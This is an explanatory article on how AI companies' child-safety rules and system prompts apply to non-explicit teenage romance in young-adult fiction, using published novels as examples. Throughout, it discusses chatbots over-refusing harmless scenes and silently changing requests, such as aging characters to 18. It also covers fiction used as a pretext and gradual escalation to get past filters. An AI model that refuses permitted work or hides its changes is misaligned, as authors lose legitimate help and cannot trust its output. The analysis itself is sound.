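# Teenage romance and sexual awakening in young-adult fiction under AI content rules

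## Young-adult romance and how chatbots are kept within rules

Publishers aim young-adult (YA) fiction at readers of roughly 12 to 18, and its protagonist is usually a teenager. First love is one of its oldest subjects, along with puberty and identity. Some YA writers now draft with chatbots such as ChatGPT, which use a language model to generate text in response to written requests. The companies that make these chatbots forbid sexual content involving minors, including in fiction, and count anyone under 18, real or fictional, as a minor, whatever the local age of consent.

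Much YA fiction comes close to that ban without breaking it. It relies on non-explicit treatment, which conveys attraction, a relationship or the fact of a sexual experience without describing sexual acts or presenting a minor as an object of desire. Sexualisation means presenting a minor as an object of sexual interest. Company policies forbid it but seldom define it, and the companies have published little about stories that avoid it. This leaves open how the current rules apply to non-explicit treatment, and what happens to a draft when a chatbot refuses such a scene or writes something other than what the author asked for.

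### What the category covers

Critics usually date the genre from Maureen Daly's 1942 novel *Seventeenth Summer*, whose success showed publishers that they could sell romances for teenagers. Librarians shaped the category because they wanted books to fill the gap between the children's room and the adult shelves. Light romances did well through the 1950s. In the late 1960s harsher, more realistic novels displaced them, as S. E. Hinton's *The Outsiders* and Paul Zindel's *The Pigman* gave teenage readers unidealised characters, colloquial speech and sometimes unhappy endings. Romance came back in the 1980s, mostly in series that publishers sold under a brand instead of an author's name, and in this century it has spread into paranormal and dystopian stories.

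Judy Blume's *Are You There God? It's Me, Margaret.* (1970) follows a sixth-grader, whose parents come from different faiths, through her worries about bras, boys and menstruation. The book is about puberty and has no major love story. In Blume's *Forever...* (1975), Katherine, a high-school senior, meets Michael at a New Year's Eve party. They date, take things slowly, and eventually sleep together. Blume treats sex as a matter of feelings and health more than morals, and she writes about it so frankly that people have tried to censor the book for decades.

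Nancy Garden's *Annie on My Mind* (1982) is about a different uncertainty. The narrator, Liza, meets Annie when they are both 17, and has to work out what it means that she has fallen in love with a girl. Alice Oseman's *Heartstopper*, which began as a webcomic in 2016, follows two boys at an English school who become friends and then a couple. One of them had assumed he was straight, and he spends much of the story looking for the right word for his sexuality. In the early volumes, they only hold hands and kiss.

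Publishers sort such books by the reader's age. Middle-grade fiction, for readers of 8 to 12, focuses on friends and family and allows no romance beyond a kiss. *Margaret* is usually classed as middle-grade, although Blume is closely associated with YA. YA starts at age 12. The next category is new adult fiction, a term St. Martin's Press coined in 2009 when it called for manuscripts similar to YA that it could market to adults. Its characters are 18 or older, and they are leaving home, choosing careers and having sex lives typical of their age.

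Many YA writers use the closed-door scene, which breaks off before any sexual activity and resumes afterwards. The reader learns that something happened and what it meant to the two people. No ratings board enforces this convention, and *Forever...* is still YA even though it does not follow it.

"YA" names a readership, not a level of explicitness. An author who asks a chatbot for "a YA romance scene" has told it who will read the book but almost nothing about what may appear on the page. Looking at what is already published as YA doesn't settle what a chatbot should write either. The frankest passages of *Forever...* go beyond non-explicit treatment as defined above, while nothing in early *Heartstopper* comes close to that limit. The label is also a poor guide to the age of the person typing, since adults make up more than half of YA's buyers by some counts, and most of them are buying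 for themselves.

### What stands between a request and a reply

Several layers of control shape a chatbot's answer, set by different people and acting at different moments. OpenAI has described its controls in some detail, so it is the most convenient example, though other companies may build theirs differently.

The outermost layer is the usage policy, a company's rules for what customers may do with its AI. It binds the customer, not the model. OpenAI automatically monitors for violations and can act against an account, so a user may get into trouble for a scene even if the model wrote it.

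A behaviour specification governs the model instead. It is a company's published account of how its model should respond, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a long example of one. Its central device is a ranking of instructions by authority:

- Root rules come only from OpenAI, and nobody can switch them off in a conversation.
- System rules also come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by characteristics of the user, age among them.
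- Developer instructions come from the businesses that build products on the model.
- User instructions come from the person typing.
- Guidelines are defaults, such as the one against swearing, which yield to context alone. A request to talk like a pirate is enough.

When instructions conflict, those at a higher level override those at a lower one. The ban on sexual content involving minors is at the root level, the highest. In an example OpenAI gives to show how firm the ban is, a system message announces a special testing mode and tells the model to ignore every safety policy, and the model should still refuse a forbidden request. The general rule against erotica is one level lower, where OpenAI can adjust it for different audiences.

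The same document also limits refusals. The model should assume good intentions and never refuse unless the ranking of instructions requires it. Refusing a request that the company's rules allow is called over-refusal, and complying with a request that they forbid is called under-refusal.

In safety training, engineers adjust the model with examples and feedback until its answers tend to match the specification, though the match is never perfect. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists the reasons. Training may lag behind a revised rule, since the company writes the specification to run up to about three months ahead of its models. Training can also accidentally teach something that contradicts the rules. No set of examples covers every request users will make. And a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then misjudge a slightly different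 case.

That last failure seems the most likely to affect teenage romance. Suppose a model was trained on many forbidden requests that gave a character's age as under 18. If it learned to react to the age combined with any sign of attraction, rather than to sexual content, it will refuse a first kiss much as it refuses the material the ban exists for. OpenAI reports that its newer models comply better with the specification on its own tests, though it acknowledges that a small part of the gain comes from judging older models by more recent policies. An author cannot learn from an overall score how a model treats one sort of scene.

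A classifier is a separate model that works alongside the chatbot, scoring text for a particular kind of content, and it can trigger a block or a review. It may check the request before the chatbot answers, or the answer before the user sees it. Whoever runs the classifier must choose the score at which it acts. Lowering this threshold catches more forbidden material but also more innocent text.

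Many people reach a language model through a product built by another company, such as a homework helper or a fiction-writing app, and that company adds its own instructions. These can narrow what the model will write, for instance by excluding romance altogether, but they cannot override a root rule. OpenAI has also released safety policies that builders can adopt for teenage users. It otherwise gives builders wide latitude, on the theory that those who impose needlessly strict rules will lose customers in an open market. This assumes that customers can recognize when a builder's rules are too strict. Users typically do not see a builder's instructions and may not know that any exist, so a novelist who meets a refusal in a writing app can hardly tell whether the app or the underlying model is responsible.

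The last layer of rules depends on the user's age. In December 2025 OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its specification. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), these apply on top of the general rules and commit the company to putting teenagers' safety first, even where that conflicts with other goals, and to treating teenagers neither with condescension nor as adults. To identify these users, the company relies on what they tell it and on age prediction, which estimates from an account's behaviour whether its user is under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists signals that include the age of the account, the hours at which someone is active, patterns of use over time and the user's stated age.

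An account in the under-18 tier gets protections against several kinds of material, including sexual, romantic or violent role-play, in which the model speaks to the user as a character rather than narrating a story. If OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it defaults to the under-18 tier. An adult placed there by mistake can get out by sending a selfie to an identity-verification service. OpenAI calls this fast and simple, but it leaves the adult to notice the error and correct it.

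### A first-kiss scene on its way through

An adult novelist might ask a chatbot for the scene in which her two main characters, both 16, walk home after the school play and kiss. They have spent half the book failing to admit that they like each other, and the chapter is to end with the kiss.

The app she uses and the age group the system assigns her determine some of the outcome before she types anything. If she uses ChatGPT and the system classifies her as an adult, the teenage protections do not apply. If it classifies her as under 18, the model follows stricter guidance. The restriction OpenAI lists is on romantic role-play. A narrated kiss between two characters is not role-play, but a cautious model might treat it as such. If she uses a homework app whose builder has excluded romance, the model should decline under the ranking of instructions, even though no OpenAI rule itself calls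 for a refusal.

Next, a classifier may score the request, which includes two 16-year-old characters and a kiss. If the score passes the threshold, the product can return a stock apology before the chatbot generates anything.

If the first classifier doesn't block the request, it reaches the model. On an ordinary reading of the rule, a kiss that closes a chapter is not sexual content, and no higher-priority instruction forbids it, so the model should write the scene. Whether it does depends on how it learned to apply the rule in training. A second classifier may then check the finished text and withhold it, perhaps because a phrase about a racing heart scored higher than the request did. Monitoring may also flag the exchange later.

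Most of these failures look alike to a novelist. She sees a sentence or two of apology, which could come from the model, a filter, or a developer's instruction she hasn't seen. People who test chatbots from outside have the same problem, because a count of refusals measures the whole product and they need further work to find out which layer produced them.

Partial compliance is harder to recognise than a refusal. The chatbot answers, but changes, weakens or leaves out some of the requested content. It might make the two characters 18 and send them to college, reduce a kiss to a meaningful look, end the scene early, or add an aunt who advises them not to rush things. Each of these can be a reasonable piece of writing, even though it isn't what the author requested.

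OpenAI prefers that a chatbot admit when it has changed what a user asked for. In one of the company's examples, a user asks for a steamy story about two people on a train, and the approved reply says that the model cannot be sexually explicit before offering a non-graphic version. In another, a developer has told the model to use only metric units, and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it cannot answer in miles and then give the figure in kilometres. Giving the kilometres without comment counts as a violation because it misleads the user. In general, the model must not silently apply a higher-priority instruction in a way that misleads, although OpenAI makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential.

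An open substitution is acceptable by that standard when a rule requires it. The novelist reads the notice and can then write the kiss herself. If no rule requires the change, the notice is honest but the change is still a milder form of over-refusal. A silent substitution is worse for her because she may take it for the model's taste or a mistake, or miss it altogether. She could easily overlook a change of age in a long chapter, yet making both characters 18 and placing them at college moves her book from YA to new adult.

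## What the published rules say about teenage characters in love

Whether the novelist's chatbot was right to change her scene depends on what its maker forbids. OpenAI's rule on sexual content involving minors consists of two paragraphs and one example. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, covers fiction about minors in one line of a list. Neither passage mentions novels for teenagers, so most conclusions about YA romance are interpretations.

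### OpenAI's rule on minors

The version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* dated 27 October 2025 divides unwanted content into three groups. Sensitive content, such as erotica and gore, is allowed in suitable contexts. The model may not generate restricted content, such as hazardous instructions and private personal data, but it may translate, summarise or proofread such content when the user has supplied the text. Prohibited content is not allowed in any context, even when the user has supplied the text. This group consists only of sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real".

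The ban on reworking text matters to novelists because it covers their own drafts. An author can paste in a gory chapter for a grammar check, but if a passage counts as sexual content involving a minor, the model may not even correct the punctuation. OpenAI allows reworking in other cases, reasoning that a user who already has a text can do little extra harm with a translation of it. The company doesn't explain why this reasoning doesn't apply to sexual content involving minors. Presumably it objects to the material itself, whereas with a recipe for explosives it worries about what a reader might do with it.

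The model also may not introduce, elaborate on, endorse or justify such content, or suggest other ways of getting it. If a user asks for it, the model must refuse.

OpenAI makes one exception, for discussion. The model may discuss the subject in educational or sex-education contexts, and may discuss personal harm, such as a user's childhood abuse, as long as it avoids graphic description and keeps a factual tone. A teacher can therefore get help with a lesson on consent, and a survivor can talk about what happened to her. A novel is hard to fit into this exception because its author wants the model to write a scene rather than discuss a subject, and few love stories are told in a factual tone.

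The rule has one worked example, in which a user asks for a story about a high-school freshman having sex with his teacher. In the approved reply, the assistant declines and offers a related story without sexual detail, perhaps one about the psychological, ethical and legal consequences. The form of the reply fits "safe completion", which replaced OpenAI's earlier refusal style in September 2025, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*, and was meant to make answers near a safety boundary more helpful and more open.

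OpenAI's example is an easy case because an adult is abusing a pupil and the user asks outright for the sex. It offers little direct guidance on two 16-year-olds walking home from a school play, but it contains the best available clue to what OpenAI means by "sexual content". The model may still write about the pupil and the teacher, so sexual detail, rather than the premise alone, seems to put a story under the ban.

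The exception for discussion, however, suggests a broader reading. If "sexual content" meant only detailed or graphic material, OpenAI would not have needed an exception to permit non-graphic references to abuse. On this reading, the term includes any text from which the reader learns that a minor has had sex, and novelists get no exception.

The example is probably the better guide. People who draft rules often include a permission just to remove doubt, and OpenAI clearly wants the prohibited category to be narrow. It says it limits the category to this one subject "to maximize freedom for our users" and makes a rule unbreakable only where it thinks the whole range of users and developers needs one. But the company warns that the public version of the spec may not include every detail, so it may well have an unpublished working definition that settles the matter.

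### Later versions, and an exception that does not apply

OpenAI has updated the spec at least twice since October 2025. The first update, on 18 December 2025, added the Under-18 Principles for teenage users. The second, on 18 August 2026, clarified how models should relate to teenagers and handle false premises, and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. OpenAI's notes on the updates list no change to the rule on minors. Both notes refer to small unlisted edits, so a word or two of the rule may have changed, but a substantive change would be surprising.

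The rule was stable before that too. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the blogger thezvi summarised an earlier version in which sexual content involving minors was already the only prohibited category and the ban covered reworking a user's text. The rule's rank has changed, however. Until September 2025, the highest level of the spec had the same authority as system messages, which are instructions OpenAI can add to a conversation. OpenAI then moved that level above them.

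The spec's exception for artistic contexts applies only to its rule on erotica. That rule tells the model not to produce erotica, extreme gore or depictions of illegal or non-consensual sex, except in scientific, historical, news, artistic or other contexts where such content is appropriate. OpenAI adds that it is looking for ways to let users generate erotica in age-appropriate settings. A love scene between adults in a literary novel might benefit from either provision, but one involving a 17-year-old cannot, because the separate rule on minors ranks higher. Literary merit can matter in criminal law, but it is irrelevant to the rule on minors, which has no artistic exception.

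The rule on minors does not mention crushes, kissing, dating or YA fiction. This omission favours the author, because under OpenAI's general approach the model is supposed to help unless an instruction prevents it.

OpenAI's rules for customers are worded more loosely. The company's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) states that users may not exploit, endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. OpenAI also reports banning users who try to coax the model into stories that put minors in "sexually inappropriate and/or abusive situations". Taken literally, that phrase would cover much serious YA. Laurie Halse Anderson's *Speak* (1999) is about a ninth-grader who almost stops talking after an older student rapes her. OpenAI was describing people who misuse its products and presumably did not have such novels in mind, but it does not say how its reviewers distinguish misuse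 from serious fiction.

OpenAI has a stricter rule for developers who build tools for minors. They must exclude "sexually explicit or suggestive content". "Suggestive" covers more than "sexual", so a story-writing app for 14-year-olds may have to refuse scenes that ChatGPT could write for an adult novelist, even if both use the same model.

### Anthropic's policy and the word "romantic"

The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API usage policy*, an entry on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas. The policy's section on children's safety forbids users to fetishise or sexualise minors, "including in fictional settings or via roleplay with the model". Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* uses slightly broader wording, banning the sexualisation of minors "in any context, including fiction or roleplay".

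Anthropic's rule forbids sexualising someone, whereas OpenAI's forbids a kind of content. The difference could matter to a novelist, because a chapter can tell the reader that two 17-year-olds slept together without presenting either of them as an object of sexual interest. Such a chapter sexualises nobody in the ordinary sense of the word, but this is an inference, since Anthropic does not define "sexualise".

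Another line in the same list prohibits grooming, "including generating content designed to impersonate a minor". That line is about deceiving children, so it does not cover the first-person teenage narrators of many YA novels, who deceive no one.

Anthropic also bans sexually explicit content about characters of any age. Users may not depict or request sexual intercourse or sex acts, and the company lists no artistic exception. A described sexual act between two 16-year-olds therefore breaks both this rule and the rule on minors.

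Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values and priorities the company wants the model to have. It includes a short list of things Claude must never do, one of which is generating child sexual abuse material. Anthropic intends these absolute bans for flagrant cases and leaves doubtful ones to Claude's judgement. It also counts refusing to engage with fiction among the failings of an overcautious model. These rules don't settle whether Claude should write a teenage kiss, but they suggest that it should look at the particular scene before refusing.

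The system prompt for Claude's apps is far stricter. A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before every conversation, and Anthropic publishes much of what it uses in its own apps on its *System Prompts* page. In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, a 2026 model, Anthropic states that Claude "NEVER creates romantic or sexual content involving or directed at minors".

Because of the "or", romantic content can break this rule without being sexual. A love story about two 16-year-olds is romantic content involving minors, so the rule, read literally, forbids Claude's apps to write most of the novelist's book, including the first kiss.

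Anthropic may not have meant the rule to cover romance between teenage characters. The same sentence also mentions grooming and secrecy between an adult and a child, which suggests that the company was thinking of adults who pursue children, or of chatbots that flirt with them. Flirting chatbots had become a public issue in August 2025, when Reuters reported that Meta's internal standards allowed romantic conversations with children. But "directed at minors" already covers a chatbot flirting with a child, so "involving" has to add something, and the obvious addition is content in which minors appear as characters. That would include a peer romance, whether or not Anthropic had one in mind.

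The wording used to be milder. In a 2025 copy of Anthropic's *System prompts*, Claude was "cautious" about content involving minors, including creative work that someone could use to sexualise or harm children. daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* dates a much longer child-safety section, enclosed in a new tag, to 16 April 2026. The sentence about romance is inside a tag of that kind, so it was probably added in April 2026 or later.

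These prompts apply to Claude's own apps, not to products other companies build on the same model. A fiction-writing app that runs on Claude must follow the usage policy but does not have to include the sentence about romance. Anthropic limits its own consumer services to people 18 and over, so the only published text that mentions romance applies to a service meant only for adults.

The published prompt is also incomplete. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows these documents, points out that crucial portions are missing. Part of his evidence is Claude's own description of its instructions, which included blocks of text that do not appear on Anthropic's page, though Claude is not the most reliable source on this. An unpublished block could qualify or tighten the sentence about romance.

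### Google and xAI

Google and xAI have published less that is relevant to the question. Google's December 2024 *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* forbids content related to child sexual abuse or exploitation. Its guidelines for the Gemini app add that Gemini should not produce anything that exploits or sexualises children. The 2024 policy also allows exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons. Google states these exceptions for the whole policy and does not expressly exclude child safety from them. However, the ban is in the part of the policy on dangerous and illegal activity, and nothing suggests that Google would allow sexual content about minors on artistic grounds.

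xAI, the maker of Grok, banned "the sexualization or exploitation of children" in its acceptable use policy of January 2025. In system prompts that it published later that year, it told Grok not to help create child sexual abuse material, "including any fictional depictions", while placing no restrictions on fictional sexual content about adults. For Grok, then, a character's age decides more than it does for Claude, which may not depict sex acts at any age. But neither Google nor xAI discussed teenage romance in these texts, and both revise their policies often enough that an author should check the current wording.

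### Words without definitions

All the companies are precise about age but much less precise about what a writer may not do with a character of that age. None of the documents discussed here defines "sexualise".

OpenAI does define "sexual" content in its guide to the Moderation API, a free classifier for developers. The guide describes it as material meant to arouse sexual excitement, such as a description of sexual activity, and excludes sex education and wellness. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a text-only category in the same tool for sexual content involving people under 18. OpenAI does not say that the *Model Spec* uses the guide's definition. If the spec did use it, nearly all non-explicit treatment would fall outside the ban, because a writer who ends a scene before the sex begins is not trying to arouse anyone.

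Anthropic and Google come closer to defining "explicit". Anthropic's list includes intercourse, sex acts, fetishes and erotic chats, and Google's guidelines for Gemini refer to graphic sexual acts and explicit descriptions of the body. These lists help with adult characters but do not show where sexualisation begins. A writer can present a teenager as an object of desire without describing a sexual act, and both companies plainly mean to forbid that too.

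An author who misjudges the rules may have their access paused as well as a passage refused. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced warnings and temporary pauses in access for ChatGPT users, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Updates & Release Notes*, and it presents these as a way to interrupt harmful behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that its automatic safeguards can be wrong about a user, and says that a block does not by itself mean that anyone has broken the policy.

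### Seven scenes

Whether the rules allow a scene depends mostly on three phrases. OpenAI forbids "sexual content" involving minors, Anthropic's usage policy and the Google and xAI rules forbid sexualising minors, and the prompt for Claude's apps forbids "romantic or sexual content". The table applies each phrase to seven kinds of scene, all with 16-year-old characters and an adult author. Only the bottom row follows directly from the companies' wording, and the other rows are inferences.

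| Scene | "Sexual content" (OpenAI) | "Sexualise" (Anthropic, Google, xAI) | "Romantic or sexual content" (Claude's apps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crush | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if read literally |
| A first kiss | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden if read literally |
| A first period | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coming out | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, but doubtful if the scene includes a romance |
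| A couple discussing whether they are ready | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Forbidden if read literally |
| A closed-door scene with a conversation afterwards | Unsettled | Probably allowed | Forbidden if read literally |
| A described sexual act | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

A crush is not sexual content in any ordinary sense, and no rule outside Claude's apps gives a model grounds to refuse a scene in which a boy spends three days rehearsing what to say to someone he likes. A kiss is almost as clear. The bans would apply if a writer described one in a way that sexualised the characters, but a nervous, badly timed kiss after the school play is well within the limits at OpenAI, Google and xAI. In Claude's apps, whether it is allowed depends on how broadly the model interprets the word "romantic".

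A first period isn't sexual, so *Are You There God? It's Me, Margaret.* would pass on this point under all the published rules. Even if a model wrongly treated menstruation as a sexual subject, OpenAI makes an exception for sex education. The one phrase that might lead a cautious model to refuse is in the prompt for Claude's apps, where Anthropic tells Claude to avoid creative or educational content that "could be used to" sexualise or harm children. Someone could misuse almost any text about a child, so the phrase cannot sensibly forbid everything it literally covers.

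A coming-out scene is not sexual content, even though the character reveals a sexual orientation. In *Heartstopper*, Nick tells his mother that Charlie is his boyfriend, and the scene is about whether she will take it well. Under the prompt for Claude's apps, the mention of a boyfriend could count as romantic content, but a character saying only that she is gay would not. None of the companies sets a different standard for same-sex couples, so no rule would justify a model writing a girl's crush on a boy but refusing to write her crush on a girl.

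When a couple discuss whether they are ready for sex, the scene is about sex, though nothing sexual happens in it. If "sexual content" meant any text about sex, the conversation would need OpenAI's exception for sex education, which requires a factual tone that a nervous couple would not use. The worked example makes that reading doubtful, because OpenAI lets the model write about a far worse situation as long as it leaves out sexual detail. The term "sexualise" is less of a problem, because the characters are weighing a decision, and a writer who takes their doubts seriously is treating them as people with minds of their own.

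The closed-door scene is the hardest of the seven. When the story resumes, the couple talk about what happened and whether it has changed anything, so the reader knows that two minors have had sex. The story in OpenAI's example is also "without sexual detail", but it is about the consequences of abuse, whereas this couple may be happy. OpenAI also forbids the model to endorse or justify sexual content involving minors. Strictly, that rule is about endorsing or justifying the content, not the characters' choices, but a model could easily learn to accept the scene only if somebody regrets it. Judy Blume has said she wrote *Forever...* because her daughter wanted a book in which two nice kids have sex and neither of them has to die. A rule that allowed only cautionary tales would bring back the convention she was writing against.

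The ban on reworking text is a reason to read the rule narrowly here. If a closed-door scene counted as sexual content, ChatGPT could not translate or proofread any chapter that contained one, even for the chapter's own author. That would exclude much of published YA from ordinary editing, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated wish to keep the category small.

The author has a stronger case under Anthropic's usage policy, because a scene that stops beforehand does not depict intercourse or a sex act. Whether it sexualises anyone depends on how she has written the lead-up. An OpenAI-based tool for minors may exclude the scene as "suggestive", since a closed-door scene is meant to suggest what happens next.

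All four companies forbid descriptions of sexual acts involving a minor, even if both characters are 17, both are willing, and the book is good. The ban covers the frankest passages of *Forever...*. A chatbot that follows OpenAI's rule may discuss the novel's place in the history of censorship, but it should decline to translate those pages.

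## The case for a wide margin around minors

Anthropic's usage policy allows a first kiss between two 16-year-old characters, but the instructions for Claude's apps, read literally, rule it out. The difference is a margin, meaning permitted writing that a chatbot refuses or steers away from to avoid the forbidden kind. The best reasons for keeping one come from company safety teams and three child-protection bodies. Thorn is an American non-profit that builds tools for detecting child sexual abuse online. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity that finds abuse imagery and works to remove it. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from American companies and the public. All three write about abuse rather than novels, so defending a margin in YA fiction means extending arguments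 they made for other purposes.

### Two errors of unequal weight

A novelist whose chatbot refuses to write a harmless kiss loses some time and gets irritated, but she can still write the scene herself. If the chatbot writes sexual material about a child, nobody can take it back once a user has copied it. Anyone who thinks the sexual material is far worse than the refusal should accept many needless refusals to prevent one such passage.

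Suppose that complying with a request has probability *p* of producing forbidden material, that the material does harm *H*, and that refusing a harmless request does harm *C*. On average, refusing is better when *pH* exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* is above *C*/(*C* + *H*). If *H* is a thousand times *C*, the chatbot should refuse once *p* passes about one in a thousand, even though almost everyone it refuses at that threshold wanted nothing wrong.

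OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) applies similar caution to users' ages, calling the company's under-18 default "the safer route". But an adult mistaken for a minor can prove her age, while a novelist whose chatbot won't write a kiss between teenage characters has no similar way to get the refusal lifted.

Most of the evidence on how serious the worse error is comes from images of real children. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) cites a 2017 Canadian survey in which nearly 70% of survivors of recorded abuse constantly feared that someone who had seen the images would recognise them. A sexual story about a real classmate could do similar harm. When the character is invented, there is no real person to recognise, so *H* is harder to estimate for fiction, but the ban doesn't depend on that estimate.

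The formula also treats compliance as a gamble, which is more accurate for a filter than for a model. A filter can only pass or block a finished text, but a model chooses what goes into the scene and can keep *p* close to zero without refusing, for example by ending the chapter at the kiss. The asymmetry therefore justifies a wide margin only if models have high error rates in controlling what they write.

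### Fiction as a cover

Some people who ask for fiction about minors use fiction as a pretext. OpenAI describes users who coax the model into writing abusive stories and others who upload abuse imagery as part of a fictional role-play. IWF analysts found similar concealment on dark-web forums, whose members had hidden their purpose from mainstream chatbots to get help that the chatbots would otherwise have refused. A model receives the words of a request but not the motive behind them, so a safety team that has seen people misuse the phrase "it's for a novel" will reasonably give it little weight.

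However, OpenAI gives no figures, so we can't tell what share of requests for stories about teenagers comes from people who use fiction as a pretext. Even if abusers nearly always claimed to be writing fiction, that would not mean that fiction writers are often abusers. The pretext also matters less when the scene is mild. Someone with bad motives who asks for a kiss after the school play gets a page much like those in any school library. A model can refuse a sexual scene without working out whether the person asking is really a novelist.

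The company can also consider more than the fictional frame. Its classifiers take context into account, and trained staff review the conversations the classifiers flag. An uploaded abuse image gives reviewers far more information than the word "chapter" does.

### Small steps from a kiss

A defender of the margin would reply that such a person only begins with the kiss. Each new request asks for slightly more than the last, no single step looks like a change of subject, and after twenty of them the model is writing something it would have refused at first. A filter that scores each message separately may miss the drift. If models tend to go past the point where they are supposed to stop, it is prudent to set that point before the content becomes unacceptable.

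The closest evidence on text comes from companion chatbots, which companies design to maintain a relationship with the user. According to the IWF, these chatbots draw on earlier interactions and may steer a new user towards sexual talk they did not seek. So the model, as well as the user, may cause the drift. But companies market many of these products for sexual gratification, so they are a poor guide to how a general chatbot behaves when helping to write a novel. The IWF also does not say how often companion chatbots do this, and it was not studying the drafting of fiction.

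Romances also develop in small steps. The couple in a YA novel may grow closer over three hundred pages, so growing intimacy cannot by itself be a warning sign. A determined user can also approach the edge of a wide margin as gradually as that of a narrow one. It would help more if the model checked each continuation against the rule itself and considered the whole conversation, including whether the requests still concern the plot or have narrowed to physical detail. There is a good case for a small margin around described sexual activity, where a slip produces forbidden material. I know of no comparable risk in a hand-holding scene, so a margin wide enough to exclude one needs some other justification.

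### Volume without an editor

Before a love scene reaches a teenage reader in print, an editor has usually read it in context, and perhaps a librarian has too. A chatbot writes on demand, often for a single reader. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024) raises the concern that one person can now "easily create and distribute millions of pieces of content". Volume also multiplies rare mistakes. An error rate of one in ten thousand would hardly matter for a single novelist, but it would mean a hundred forbidden passages in every million requests.

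The growth that child-protection bodies have measured is in visual material. The IWF, whose remit is limited to such material, identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 the year before. NCMEC, whose figures are broader, received over 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some connection to generative AI. Amazon sent 1.1 million of them after finding possible abuse material in training data, but those reports contained nothing investigators could act on. Of the rest, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 182,000 involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse imagery. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) also lists about 3,000 reports of other forms of exploitation, such as chat-based grooming or abuse, and about 133,000 that contained too little information about how anyone had used the technology. Neither publication counts written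 stories separately.

That gap doesn't show that abusive stories are rare. The reporting duty NCMEC describes covers suspected abuse material, the enticement of children and trafficking, and a company may not think a written story falls under any of them. Even a company that makes text models may count only images. Anthropic's *Progress on our Child Safety Commitments* (2025) records 859 abuse images that the company detected among users' uploads and reported over roughly a year. Claude could produce neither images nor video at the time, yet the report gives no figure for text.

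For writing, the argument from volume rests more on reasoning than on data. The reasoning is sound for forbidden material, and it strongly supports keeping error rates low. It gives much less support to a wide margin, because scenes of chaste kissing harm nobody, however many a chatbot writes. The author also reviews what the chatbot gives her and will probably show it to others before it reaches a teenager.

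A wide margin on the big hosted chatbots may not reach the worst offenders. IWF analysts report that people who make abuse imagery prefer open-source models, which they can run on their own computers without moderation. Some forums ban members who try to use cloud services for it, because they fear that investigators could trace them. This evidence is about imagery. The offenders' caution could count in favour of company safeguards, but they fear being identified, which has little to do with whether a chatbot will write a first kiss.

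### What Safety by Design asks of text models

AI companies have publicly accepted part of this reasoning. In April 2024, Thorn and All Tech Is Human, a responsible-technology non-profit, launched a set of commitments called Safety by Design. Thorn's list of eleven signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, but not xAI.

The commitments cover a model's development, release and maintenance. A company that runs its own text model should keep abuse material out of the training data and test whether the model can be made to produce it. The company should forbid customers from using the model for sexual harm to children, scan both prompts and answers, give users a way to report problems, and act against those who break the rules. Thorn adds that companies should not offer a service in languages in which they cannot protect its users.

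Much of this is awkward to apply to fiction. Thorn defines child sexual abuse material as visual. Its broader category, child sexual exploitation material, includes text used for grooming or sexual extortion and text that promotes sexual interest in children. Within that category, "sexualising children" applies only to images, video and audio, and Thorn doesn't define "sexualising". Elsewhere Thorn tells companies to prohibit "any other sexual and violent content involving children", which is broad enough to cover a written story. A company could adopt every recommended measure and still let its chatbot write a kiss between teenage characters, since none of the measures mentions teenage romance.

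Some of the best support for a wide margin comes from a gap in Thorn's guidance on training data. Thorn asks developers of open-source image, video and audio generators to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in the training data, because a model that has learned from both may combine them. In 2024 it made no such request for text, where separation would be difficult because a language model trained on a wide range of books has probably learned from both children's stories and adult love scenes. By October 2025, in its progress report *Safety by Design* (2025), Thorn wanted more companies to address this risk "across all modalities, not just audiovisual". Until they do, a text model has probably learned enough to produce forbidden material, and only its safety training and the filters around it prevent this, so some caution near the line is sensible.

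Anthropic says that it applies the commitments to Claude by running classifiers on prompts and answers, and that it updated these classifiers using Thorn's advice about the signs of grooming. When a prompt breaks its policy, Anthropic may warn or suspend the user or automatically modify the prompt. If a classifier wrongly flags an author's prompt, Claude could therefore answer an altered version of it.

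The commitments are voluntary, and Meta (2024) promised only to apply them "as appropriate". Thorn reports that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content in the first year. It relied on unverified data from the companies, however, and does not say how many of the attempts involved text. Thorn also has a commercial interest in the subject because it offers detection products to AI developers, though that is little reason to dismiss its advice.

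### Grooming and normalisation

Thorn says that the harms of generative AI "continue into text". One fear is that offenders will use chatbots to write the messages they send to approach children. Another is that writing that treats sexual interest in children as acceptable will weaken the inhibitions of people who have that interest.

The most concrete evidence on text is about role-play. IWF analysts found companion chatbots modelled as children that invited users to act out abuse. *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse* (Hardy, 2025) describes child characters on one platform who appeared to be as young as seven. The same platform displayed criminal images. These are flagrant breaches of every rule in the previous section, and catching them doesn't require a margin. The effect of companion chatbots on the children who talk to them is a separate problem.

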